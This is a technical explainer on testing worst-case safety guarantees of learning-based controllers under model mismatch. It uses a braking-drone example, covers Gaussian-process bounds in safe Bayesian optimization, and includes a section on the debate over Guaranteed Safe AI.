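# Testing the safety guarantees of learning-based controllers under worst-case model mismatch

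## What a robust safety guarantee claims and what a test can show

Feedback control regulates a machine by repeated measurement and correction. Sensors measure the machine's state (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt), a controller computes a command for the motors from that state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The rule that maps states to commands is the policy. Designing a policy, or proving anything about it, usually requires a dynamics model, which is a set of equations that predict how the state changes under a given command.

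A learning-based controller is a feedback controller in which an algorithm has fitted some part to data. That part can be the dynamics model, the policy or the safety certificate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that learn the dynamics model by regression, by neural network or as a Gaussian process (a statistical model that returns a prediction with an error estimate). It also lists methods that learn the policy from trial and error or by imitating an expert. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety certificate as a function of the state that is non-negative exactly on a set of states where suitable commands can keep the machine within its constraints.

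No model matches its machine exactly. Payloads shift, battery voltage drops, and a fitted model has errors wherever data were sparse. Model mismatch, or model discrepancy, is the difference between how the real system moves and how the model predicts it will move. Schoellig and colleagues combine model error and outside disturbances such as wind into one term of the equations, because a proof can treat them the same way. A robust safety guarantee is a proof that the machine stays within its constraints as long as the mismatch stays inside a stated set, called the mismatch bound.

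### A drone that has to stop

A drone descends towards the ground at 2 m/s. In its model, full thrust slows the descent at 4 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v at a constant deceleration a is v²/(2a), so in the model the drone needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.50 m to stop.

The real drone may brake less well, for example because of a worn propeller or a downdraught. Suppose its designers allow for a mismatch of up to 1.5 m/s². In the worst case that leaves 2.5 m/s² of braking, so the drone needs 2²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.80 m to stop from 2 m/s. The safe set is the set of states from which the guarantee holds. At speed v its edge is at v²/5, which is 0.20 m at 1 m/s, 0.80 m at 2 m/s and 1.80 m at 3 m/s.

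If the true mismatch is instead 2.5 m/s², only 1.5 m/s² of braking remains and the drone needs 1.33 m to stop. If it starts braking at 0.80 m, it hits the ground at about 1.26 m/s. The 0.80 m was calculated correctly, but from a mismatch bound that was too low.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used a model with the same components as this example to fly real quadrotors. It includes altitude, vertical speed, thrust, gravity and an unknown force that depends on the state, with a floor at 0 m and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

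### The guarantee, with its quantifiers

Write C for the constraint set (all states that break no rule), S for the safe set and W for the mismatch bound. The guarantee then reads:

*There is a policy such that, for every start x(0) in S and every mismatch d(t) that stays in W, the state x(t) stays in C at all times t ≥ 0.*

S is usually smaller than C, and a tester who confuses them will start trials from states the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, a drone at a height of 0.30 m and falling at 2 m/s has not yet violated a constraint, but it needs 0.50 m to stop even if the model is perfect, so a crash from that state is not evidence against the guarantee.

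*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) treats the mismatch as a signal over time. It requires the constraints to hold "in spite of any disturbance signal" with values in the bound, including one that pushes down for a second and then up. Fisac and colleagues instead assume that the mismatch is a fixed but unknown function of the state, so only the first formulation covers a gust that comes and goes while the drone hovers in place.

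The order of the quantifiers also matters. The policy is chosen first and must handle every mismatch in W without advance information about which one will occur. A tester may therefore study the finished controller and then pick the mismatch in W that is worst for it. This test is fair even if that mismatch would be unlikely in normal use.

### How three families of method use the bound

Engineers often enforce the guarantee with a safety filter, a component between the learned policy and the motors that overrides any command that would take the machine out of the safe set. The main designs differ in how they use the value of W in the calculation.

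Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game in which the controller picks commands to keep the machine far from the constraint boundary and an opponent picks mismatches from W to bring it close. The value of a state is the smallest clearance the machine will ever have, starting from that state, if both play their best. A computer finds the value by working backwards in time, maximising over commands and minimising over mismatches at each step, until the values stop changing. States with a value of zero or more form the safe set, and no larger safe set exists for the bound W. For the drone, the best command is full thrust and the worst mismatch is 1.5 m/s² downwards throughout, so the value at altitude z and descent speed v is z − v²/5. Fisac and colleagues let the learned policy fly while the value is positive and switch to the computed safest command when it reaches zero. The drawback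 is that the standard computation, which runs on a grid over the state space, grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Schoellig and colleagues note.

A control barrier function (CBF) does not require solving a game. The designer proposes a function h that is non-negative on the intended safe set, and the controller must keep ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, h may not fall at all. The controller computes ḣ from the model, so under mismatch the true ḣ can be lower than the limit. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) tabulates eleven published remedies, all of which add a margin to the condition. If the mismatch has size at most p, the simplest margin is ‖∇h‖ × p, where ‖∇h‖ is the steepness of h. This is the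 most that the mismatch can subtract from ḣ. For the drone, one choice is h = z − v²/5. The mismatch acts only on the speed, so at 2 m/s the margin is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 m/s, and at 0.80 m the condition then requires the full 4 m/s² of thrust. Without the margin, 2.5 m/s² satisfies the condition, but a drone with the worst allowed mismatch would get only 1.0 m/s² of it.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to plan a short sequence of commands, applies the first, and plans again at the next time step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains the tube version, in which a feedback term pulls the real state towards the planned one. Because the mismatch is bounded, the deviation stays inside a fixed set around the plan, called the tube. The planner then works with constraints shrunk by the width of the tube. It must also hold back some thrust for corrections.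 Cancelling a steady push of 1.5 m/s² takes 1.5 m/s² of thrust, so the drone's plan may brake at 2.5 m/s² at most. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turns this method into a filter for any learned policy. At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the learned one that still leaves a plan ending in a set already known to be safe. If it finds none, the machine follows the last good plan to its end, where a backup controller takes over. The paper proves that the constraints then hold at all future times.

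All of these methods take W as an input, and a wider W leaves the drone less room to fly. At a bound of 3 m/s², the drone's safe altitude at 2 m/s rises from 0.80 m to 2.00 m, and at 4 m/s² no altitude is enough. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the bound small, whether they assume it or learn it from flight data. Fisac and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which conservative bounds restrict the learning algorithm, but guarantees based on bounds that don't capture the system's real behaviour may not apply to it.

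### Worst-case and high-probability guarantees

Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims by strength. Hard constraints always hold, probabilistic constraints hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints only penalise violations, which encourages safe behaviour but does not guarantee it. The guarantee above is a hard one.

Sometimes a hard guarantee is impossible. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, point out that Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite bound covers all of it. If the drone's mismatch at any moment were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the bound of 1.5 m/s² would be three standard deviations, and a random draw would exceed it in the downward direction about once in 740. They therefore require only that the state satisfy the constraints with at least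 a chosen probability at each time step. Even if that probability is 99%, every flight of a hundred steps could contain a violation, provided the violation is equally likely to fall at any step.

There is a similar gap when a Gaussian process supplies the bound. Fisac and colleagues build W at each state as an interval around the predicted mismatch. For one disturbance component and a probability of 95%, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. It contains the true mismatch with the chosen probability at any single state, but a flight passes through many states, and the chance that the interval is right at all of them can be much lower. They define the joint probability over a whole boundary, but their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, so they also offer a local check that needs less computation and say that it does not ensure safety globally.

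The probability can also apply to the guarantee as a whole. A theorem in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) states that "with probability at least δ, every solution" that starts close enough keeps its tracking error below a bound. The theorem concerns only tracking and gives no constraint such as a floor. Its guarantee covers either every such flight or none, depending on whether the learned error bound is correct. A thousand flights on one learned model therefore provide only one sample of whether the bound is correct.

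Probabilistic guarantees also depend on assumptions. *Neural Barriers* (2026) attaches a probability bound to a learned barrier, but the bound relies on smoothness assumptions about the dynamics, which can be false.

### Three ways a guarantee can fail

Suppose the drone starts braking at an indicated height of 0.80 m and a descent speed of 2 m/s, which is inside the computed safe set, but hits the ground at 0.71 m/s. Several different explanations are possible.

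*An assumption was false.* The mismatch may have been 1.81 m/s² when the proof allowed 1.5. Other assumptions can also fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof, for example, assumes that the state is fully observed, and an altimeter that reads 10 cm too high would produce the same crash. Alan and colleagues show the effect of a wrong bound in simulation, on an inverted pendulum under a sideways force that switches between 2 N in either direction and zero. The pendulum stays in its safe set when the margin uses the correct bound, but leaves it when the margin uses half that bound. With double the correct bound, it stays inside but uses a smaller part of the set.

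When an assumption behind a safety proof is false, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still remain safe. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the learned component of a filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. Across 16 simulated obstacle layouts, the filtered vehicle was unsafe in none at a friction of 0.85 and in one at 0.70. Without the filter, the planner was unsafe in three and seven, respectively. The filter seems to have helped even when its assumption was false, though 16 layouts is a small sample. Alan and colleagues give theoretical support for this, at least for barrier functions. They show that when a bound is underestimated, it is still possible, under some further conditions, to prove that the system stays in a somewhat larger set and to compute how much larger.

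*The proof or the computation was wrong.* Suppose a coarse grid or a poorly trained network gave 0.70 m as the edge of the safe set at 2 m/s, and the drone began braking there with a mismatch of exactly 1.5 m/s². It would hit the ground at 0.71 m/s even though every assumption was true. Wang and colleagues define a certificate as a function whose properties establish safety "if they hold", which does not imply that anyone can check those properties efficiently. Freire and colleagues remark that learning-based constructions of certificates usually lack formal guarantees and rely on accepting mild violations.

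*The running code differed from the controller in the proof.* Brunke and colleagues note that control designs commonly assume continuous time, while the implementation samples the state at intervals and often holds each command constant in between. The theorem may therefore be correct but not apply to the code that ran. If full thrust arrives 50 milliseconds after the drone crosses the 0.80 m line, the drone falls another 10 cm at 2 m/s, starts braking at 0.70 m, and again lands at 0.71 m/s.

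A tester can't distinguish these explanations by impact speed, and each calls for a different repair, whether a wider bound, a corrected certificate, or faster code. To distinguish them, the tester has to record the actual mismatch during the trial, the true state, and the time at which each command took effect. How a failure is classified also depends on the wording of the theorem. If the designers had included a 50 millisecond delay in the model, a 60 millisecond delay would count as a false assumption.

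### Why one violation outweighs any number of successes

A worst-case guarantee covers every start in the safe set and every mismatch that stays within the bound for the whole run. If the other assumptions also hold, a single violation refutes the claim that this machine is safe under those conditions, however contrived the mismatch was and however many flights went well beforehand. The fault may lie in the proof or in the code. The crash with a mismatch of 2.5 m/s² shows that the bound doesn't fit the drone, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the mismatch exceeded the bound.

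A single violation is only weak evidence against a high-probability guarantee, because a 99% guarantee allows some violations. The tester must first establish whether the 99% refers to time steps, flights or learned models, and then show that violations occur more often than the guarantee allows.

Successful trials can't prove that a certificate is correct. In the earlier drone example, the computed edge was 0.70 m when it should have been 0.80 m. If the mismatch on ordinary days never exceeds 1.0 m/s², the drone stops within 0.67 m, so a thousand descents from 0.70 m all end with at least 3 cm to spare even though the certificate is wrong. Only a mismatch between about 1.14 and 1.5 m/s² exposes the error, and more descents in the same weather don't test that range. Finitely many trials also can't cover all the starting states and mismatch signals in the claim, or run forever. Successes can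 support a weaker, statistical claim, and the number needed can be calculated.

For this drone, a single trial that starts at the edge and applies the full 1.5 m/s² downwards is far more informative than the thousand calm ones. A stronger downward push is always worse, so if the drone stops under the strongest push, it will also stop under every weaker one. That conclusion depends on the equations of motion. Without them, the trial would show only how the drone responds to that one push. Mismatches can rarely be ranked this way for a learned policy on a machine with a dozen state variables. The most harmful one may be a moderate push at a bad moment, so testers have to search for it.

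## Turning the theorem into conditions that can be tested

A published safety theorem is often only two or three lines long because most of its assumptions appear elsewhere in the paper. The sampling period may be in the problem statement, the thrust limits in a definition, and the bound on the mismatch in a numbered assumption several pages earlier. Before any trial, a tester has to collect all of these assumptions and rewrite each as a statement that a measurement could contradict. For example, "the disturbance is bounded" has to become something like "the disturbance never exceeds 1.5 m/s²", because every finite measurement is consistent with a bound of unspecified size.

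A template makes it easier to notice what is missing. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, write safety claims in this form:

*init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)\*] guarantee*

If the system starts in a state that satisfies *init*, then every run of the loop in parentheses, however often it repeats, ends in a state that satisfies *guarantee*. In each pass, the environment acts (*env*), an untrusted controller requests a command (*aux*), a safety controller accepts or replaces it (*ctrl*), and the machine moves for at most T seconds (*plant*). *Init* defines the starting set, *aux* contains the actuator limits, and *plant* contains the equations of motion and the sampling period. The template has no separate term for sensor error, which Schoellig and colleagues include in their general control problem as a second unknown signal alongside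 the disturbance.

Guarantees for learned components depend on assumptions about the data. For Gaussian processes, Schoellig and colleagues list the assumption that noise is independent and identically distributed, which a sensor that drifts as it warms up would violate. They list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error without a dynamics model. A theorem about such a controller must therefore cover something added around the policy, usually a safety filter, and the tester should find out which component it covers.

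### The assumptions behind the drone's guarantee

For the braking drone, with its 4 m/s² of thrust and its safe set that ends at a height of v²/5, the list looks like this:

| Assumption | What the drone's proof takes for granted | Observation that would show it false | Possible before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the mismatch | An extra vertical acceleration and nothing else | Thrust that lags behind a sudden change of command | Yes, on a test stand |
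| Size of the mismatch | Never above 1.5 m/s² | Full-thrust braking at less than 2.5 m/s² | Yes, for the loads and winds of the test days only |
| State measurement | Exact height and speed | An external camera system that disagrees with the altimeter | Yes indoors; harder over water or dust |
| Sampling period | Continuous control | Any gap between time stamps in the controller's log | Yes; every digital controller has such gaps |
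| Delay | None | A pause between a command and the rise in thrust | Yes, with the flight computer under full load |
| Actuator limits | Full thrust always available | A lower thrust reading, for example on a weak battery | Yes, for each battery state tried |
| Solver feasibility | Nothing, because the braking rule is a formula; an MPC filter would need a valid plan | A late or missing plan in the log | Yes, for the states tried |
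| Starting set | Height of at least v²/5 when the filter takes over | A handover below that height | Only in part, because later missions decide it |
| Time horizon | All future time | An assumption that fails late in a flight, such as thrust on an emptying battery | Yes for one full battery; never for all time |

Most of these observations can show that an assumption is false, but their absence can't show that it is true. Since every digital controller breaks the assumption of continuous control, the tester should ask the designers for a version of the theorem that includes the sampling period. With a period of 20 milliseconds, the edge of the safe set at 2 m/s has to move from 0.80 m to at least 0.84 m.

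How often the solver must succeed depends on the method. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter can fall back on the last good plan, so its solver needs to succeed only at the start. A filter without such a fallback needs a valid plan at every step.

The rows also overlap. The designers can count a weak battery as a lower thrust limit or as part of the mismatch. If they count it as mismatch and it reduces braking by 1.0 m/s², only 0.5 m/s² remains for wind. They can also easily leave an effect like this out of both rows, assuming each time that the other row covers it.

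### Why the form of the mismatch matters

A bound of 1.5 m/s² limits the size of the mismatch, whatever its cause. The cause still matters to the tester, because a measurement that detects mismatch from one cause can miss mismatch from another.

When a model parameter is wrong, the size of the mismatch can depend on the command. Suppose the drone has 15% more mass than its model assumes. Gravity accelerates it at 9.81 m/s², so in the model full thrust has to supply 13.81 m/s² to leave 4 m/s² for braking. With the extra mass, the same thrust supplies only 12.01 m/s², a loss of 1.80 m/s². In hover, where thrust is lower, the loss is only 1.28 m/s². A tester who measures the mismatch in hover will conclude that the bound holds, and the drone will then brake from 0.80 m and hit the ground at 0.69 m/s. The tester has to measure the mismatch at full thrust, because safety depends on that command.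 The mass error stays the same throughout a flight, so a few full-thrust flights should be enough to estimate it.

An additive bounded force, such as a gust, can change at any moment and doesn't depend on what the drone is doing, so a fixed load can't reproduce it. The test has to vary the force over time, because on some machines a force that reverses in step with the machine's own oscillation does far more harm than a steady force of the same size.

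When the model error depends on the state, tests need to cover the states where the error is large. For example, rotors can lose thrust when a drone descends into its own downwash. Suppose the loss is 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s of descent speed. No number of trials at up to 2 m/s will show a loss above 1.0 m/s², but the bound of 1.5 m/s² fails at any speed above 3 m/s.

Omitted dynamics are the hardest to fit into the theorem. The drone's model, for example, leaves out the time its motors need to speed up. If the drone is descending at a steady speed when the filter commands full thrust, the model predicts 4 m/s² of braking immediately, but the real drone has none at first, so the mismatch starts at 4 m/s². If the thrust then closes the gap exponentially with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the mismatch stays above the bound for about 49 milliseconds. Averaged over the whole stop, the mismatch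 is only about 0.36 m/s², so the problem will not show in a log that records averages. The lag also depends on earlier commands, so no function of height and speed can describe it. To find the lag, the tester changes the command suddenly and records the thrust at intervals much shorter than the lag.

### How a faulty controller can pass a proof

A theorem can prove nothing about the controller even if its list of assumptions is correct. Selvaraj and colleagues study two ways this happens in differential dynamic logic, a language for stating and proving claims about systems that mix software with continuous motion. They check their proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

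The example is a car that has to stop before an obstacle. The model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop, which sounds reasonable because no controller could stop for an obstacle that appears right in front of the car. The safety controller is faulty because it only checks that the car won't pass the obstacle during the next period, without checking whether the car can still stop afterwards.

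Suppose the car is stopped 1 m from the obstacle, the period is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and the assumed braking deceleration is 3 m/s². The untrusted controller requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². The safety controller allows this because even at 2 m/s² the car would only just reach the obstacle by the end of the period. One second later, the car has travelled 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop, but only 0.1 m remains.

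KeYmaera X accepts the proof even though a real car would crash. The assumption about the obstacle applies again on each pass through the loop, so the model now requires at least 0.54 m of free road and discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was, leaving only runs in which it has moved out of the way. Selvaraj and colleagues call this kind of controller "exploiting".

Selvaraj and colleagues exclude the faulty proof with a condition on the loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after each pass through the loop and implies the guarantee. The faulty proof uses the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle". Their condition requires an invariant under which the surroundings can always make certain moves listed by the modeller, here leaving the obstacle in place or moving it further away. "The car can still stop", or v² ≤ 2 × 3 × (distance to the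 obstacle), meets this requirement. Under the faulty controller, v² is 3.24 after one second and the right-hand side is 0.6, so the invariant is broken and the proof fails. The proof succeeds for a corrected controller that accepts a request only if the car could still stop after a full period of maximum acceleration.

In the other error, an unchallenged controller, the model also assumes that the untrusted controller never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance within one period. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this already keeps the car safe, so the same faulty safety controller passes the proof. The error can be detected by deleting the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the controller. Checking that the model allows at least one safe run isn't enough,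 because the over-restricted model has many. Selvaraj and colleagues also applied both conditions to an existing proof for the European Train Control System, and the proof passed.

Their evidence consists of one worked example and one existing model, so it doesn't show how common these errors are. It does suggest checking, for any theorem, whether the controller can influence the quantities that the assumptions restrict. The drone's controller can, because the drone loses thrust in a fast descent. If its policy commands a dive at 4 m/s, the mismatch reaches 2.0 m/s² and the theorem no longer applies. A tester who discards every flight in which the mismatch exceeded 1.5 m/s² will discard these dives and repeat the mistake in the car's proof.

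### What to settle before the first trial

The tester should define a violation before anyone knows the results. For the drone, a violation can be defined as dropping below a virtual floor 1 m above the real one. This is cheaper than waiting for contact with the ground, and it lets the tester measure the overshoot. An external camera system should measure the height, because the drone's own altimeter is part of the system under test.

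The criterion needs a tolerance for measurement error. If the drone starts at the edge of the safe set and the full mismatch acts, the theorem predicts that it stops exactly at the floor, so unbiased measurement noise would make about half of these correct stops look like violations. At 2 m/s, a tolerance of 1 cm would miss a braking shortfall of only about 0.03 m/s², but a tolerance of 5 cm would miss one of 0.15 m/s², a tenth of the mismatch bound. The measured mismatch needs a tolerance as well. If its error can reach 0.1 m/s² and a violation occurs at a measured 1.45 m/s², the true mismatch may have been above the 1.5 m/s² bound.

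The budget is the number of flights, simulator runs and hours available for the test. It belongs in the report, because a search that finds nothing means little unless readers know how hard the tester looked.

The stopping rule matters most for probabilistic guarantees. Suppose the guarantee is that at least 99% of flights are safe, but 5% actually fail, independently of one another. A fixed plan of 60 flights then has a 4.6% chance of showing no failures. A tester who keeps flying until 60 flights in a row are safe will eventually get them, after about 410 flights on average. A report that mentioned only those last 60 would look just as good as one from a fixed plan with no failures.

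Finally, the plan should state which results would count against the guarantee. A single violation counts against a worst-case guarantee if the flight's records show that every assumption held. If the records are incomplete, the tester should report the flight as undecided and not quietly repeat it. The plan should also name the software version, because flights before a retraining don't count for the new policy unless the theorem covers any policy behind the same filter.

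### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

AI safety researchers also dispute whether an unproved model can support a guarantee. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems carry a quantitative guarantee built from a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The proof holds relative to the world model. They accept that the model may be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A machine that acts quickly therefore needs a very small ε. A ten-minute flight at 50 steps a second has 30,000 steps, so an ε of one in a million gives a bound of 97%, but one in ten thousand gives only 5%. They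 also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical machines. He notes that engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved anything about the landing. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, "rough approximations" of a machine's behavior "over short periods of time". He also asks how anyone could know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and needn't verify arbitrary ones.

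Another co-author, Ammann (2025), gave a longer reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She concedes that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. For example, one can correctly claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. She adds that a monitor can switch to a backup controller when observations depart from the model. Her example of a good enough abstraction is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. She acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified error bound, so the example is evidence that a rough model can be useful, not that it can be sound. In a comment on her reply, one reader called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be both feasible and non-vacuous.

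Both sides are partly right about the drone. Ammann has in mind inequalities like "at most 1.5 m/s²", and the proof requires nothing more exact. However, the value 1.5 does not come from any proof. A bound of 4 m/s² would be much easier to defend, but then no altitude would be safe for the drone, which is what the commenter means by "vacuous".

By 2026 Ammann was directing Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. This is close to Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies, but Dickson reaches a different conclusion. The programme will provide less physical evidence than planned. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency has dropped a second funding call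 for cyber-physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, while existing projects continue. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, so the decision isn't evidence that the world models failed.

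## Checking the bound on model mismatch

The drone's proof assumes the bound of 1.5 m/s², so the bound has to come from flight data. A tester first computes the residual, the measured next state minus the predicted one. Suppose the drone descends at 2.00 m/s and gets full thrust for 0.02 seconds. The model predicts that the descent speed falls by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 m/s, to 1.92 m/s, but the sensors measure 1.94 m/s. The residual is 0.02 m/s, and dividing it by 0.02 seconds gives a mismatch of 1.0 m/s².

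If sensor noise can make each speed reading wrong by 0.01 m/s, the difference between the two readings can be wrong by 0.02 m/s, which is as much as the whole residual. Over a window of 0.2 seconds, the same errors distort the mismatch by only 0.1 m/s². But a longer window blurs any mismatch shorter than the window, such as the 49 milliseconds of excess mismatch from the drone's motor lag. A tester who wants both low noise and a short window needs a better sensor.

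Suppose that 500 residuals all come out below 1.2 m/s². The proof needs a bound at every state the drone could reach, but the flights covered only 500 of them. Extending the bound to the rest requires an assumption. Gaussian process and Lipschitz bounds assume that the mismatch changes smoothly from one state to the next, while conformal bounds and measured sim-to-real gaps assume that future flights resemble past ones.

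### Gaussian process bands

To fit a Gaussian process, an engineer picks a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how similar the mismatch should be at states x and x′. The kernel's length scale controls how fast this similarity fades with distance. The fitted process gives each state a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), where σ(x) is small near the measured states and large far from them. The bound is the band μ(x) ± βσ(x), so its width depends on β.

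The β of 1.96 that Fisac and colleagues use for 95% at a single state is correct only if the mismatch is a random draw from the Gaussian process the engineer chose. A real drone has one fixed mismatch function, though, and a safety proof needs the band to contain it at all states at once, after every update. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a β that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ. They derive it from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

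*β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))*

R limits the size of the sensor noise, λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured states, and I is the identity matrix. All of these are known or at least familiar to an engineer. The harder quantity is B, an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions built from the kernel.

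The RKHS norm measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel, and rapid wiggles raise it a lot. For a weighted sum of kernel bumps with weights aᵢ and centres xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j). If the kernel has a height of 1, one bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and four such bumps too far apart to overlap have a norm of 2.

β can never be smaller than B. If the regression assumes the right noise level, R/√λ equals 1, and for δ = 1% the square root is at least √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03. A function with a norm of 10 therefore needs a β of at least 13.

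Residuals can't confirm B, the assumed limit on the norm, because a narrow spike between two measured states raises the norm but doesn't appear in the data. Only the assumption that B holds rules out such a spike. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Several give only lower limits or need exact values of the function, which nobody has.

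### What happens when β is a guess

The best evidence on wrong values of β comes from safe Bayesian optimization, which tunes a controller by trying parameter values on the real machine, with the requirement that performance stay above a threshold in every trial. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and tries only parameters that are safe according to the band and an assumed limit on the slope. The unknown function is performance over controller parameters rather than mismatch over states, but the band is the same.

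SafeOpt's proof requires a valid β. The older formulas for β were so conservative that the algorithm could hardly explore, and Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead. Published studies, including some on quadrotors and robot learning, set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such constants have often worked in practice, but they object that the proof no longer applies and that nobody can tune the constant by trial and error on a machine that must never fail.

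They first tested how often the band is wrong at β = 2. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each function. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale, then checked on a fine grid whether the band contained the whole function. The paper reports violations in "2727±3882 (average ± SD) of these runs (all 10000 repetitions for all 100 functions)". The wording is ambiguous, but an average with a standard deviation makes sense only across functions, and the paper calls the result "a rather sizeable proportion". It probably means that the band failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, or 27%.

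The failures must cluster heavily in some of the functions. If every function had failed on either all of its data sets or none, an average of 2,727 failures would come with a standard deviation of about 4,450, and the reported 3,882 isn't far below that. The clustering may be because, according to the printed settings, the measurements came from between 0 and 1 while the check covered −2 to 2. Far from any data, the band at β = 2 is ±2 (for a kernel of height 1), so a function that exceeds 2 there leaves the band whatever the noise does. A drone has only one mismatch function per configuration, so a tester who repeated the same flights would probably see violations almost never or almost every time, and would learn little about the next drone from either result.

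A broken band doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. On the worst of the hundred functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs at β = 2 tried at least one unsafe parameter. The average across the hundred functions was 3.95%. On the worst function, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe with the proved β and the correct norm of 10, but 1,338 were when the norm was set to 2.5.

| β used by SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
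|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

In the row for a norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs over all functions is 0.859%, below the 1% probability that the guarantee allows. A tester who pooled the runs would therefore have passed the algorithm, even though its central assumption was wrong by a factor of four. The guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function unsafe runs were thirteen times as frequent as it allows.

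Choosing a very high norm to be safe doesn't work well either. At twice the correct norm, two runs in three never got started.

The length scale is a risk as well as the norm. The paper reports that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe when the engineers' length scale was four times the true one. It also reports 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function, or 9.43%. The two figures can't both be right, because the worst function can't fail less often than the average one, but both are far above 1%.

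### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose removing the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), instead needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the unknown function can change, and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a trial at x gave the result y, then the true performance at another setting x′ is at least y − E − L × (distance from x to x′). LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set if this lower bound reaches the threshold. With y = 0.9, E = 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, every setting within a distance of 0.15 from x is safe.

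The proof takes one line and involves no probability. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad β now affects only performance, not safety. In the same comparison as the table, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt.

However, LoSBO had a very good L in these runs, because the experimenters computed the steepest slope from the target function itself and added 10%. A tester with a real machine can't do this, so the zero confirms the proof but doesn't measure how well an engineer would guess L. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) presents the same results to control engineers and suggests taking L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. If L comes from a simulation,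 somebody has to check that model too.

Noise can make a barely safe setting look unsafe and trigger a needless emergency stop, as with the drone that stops exactly at its floor. Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice the true noise limit in their experiments.

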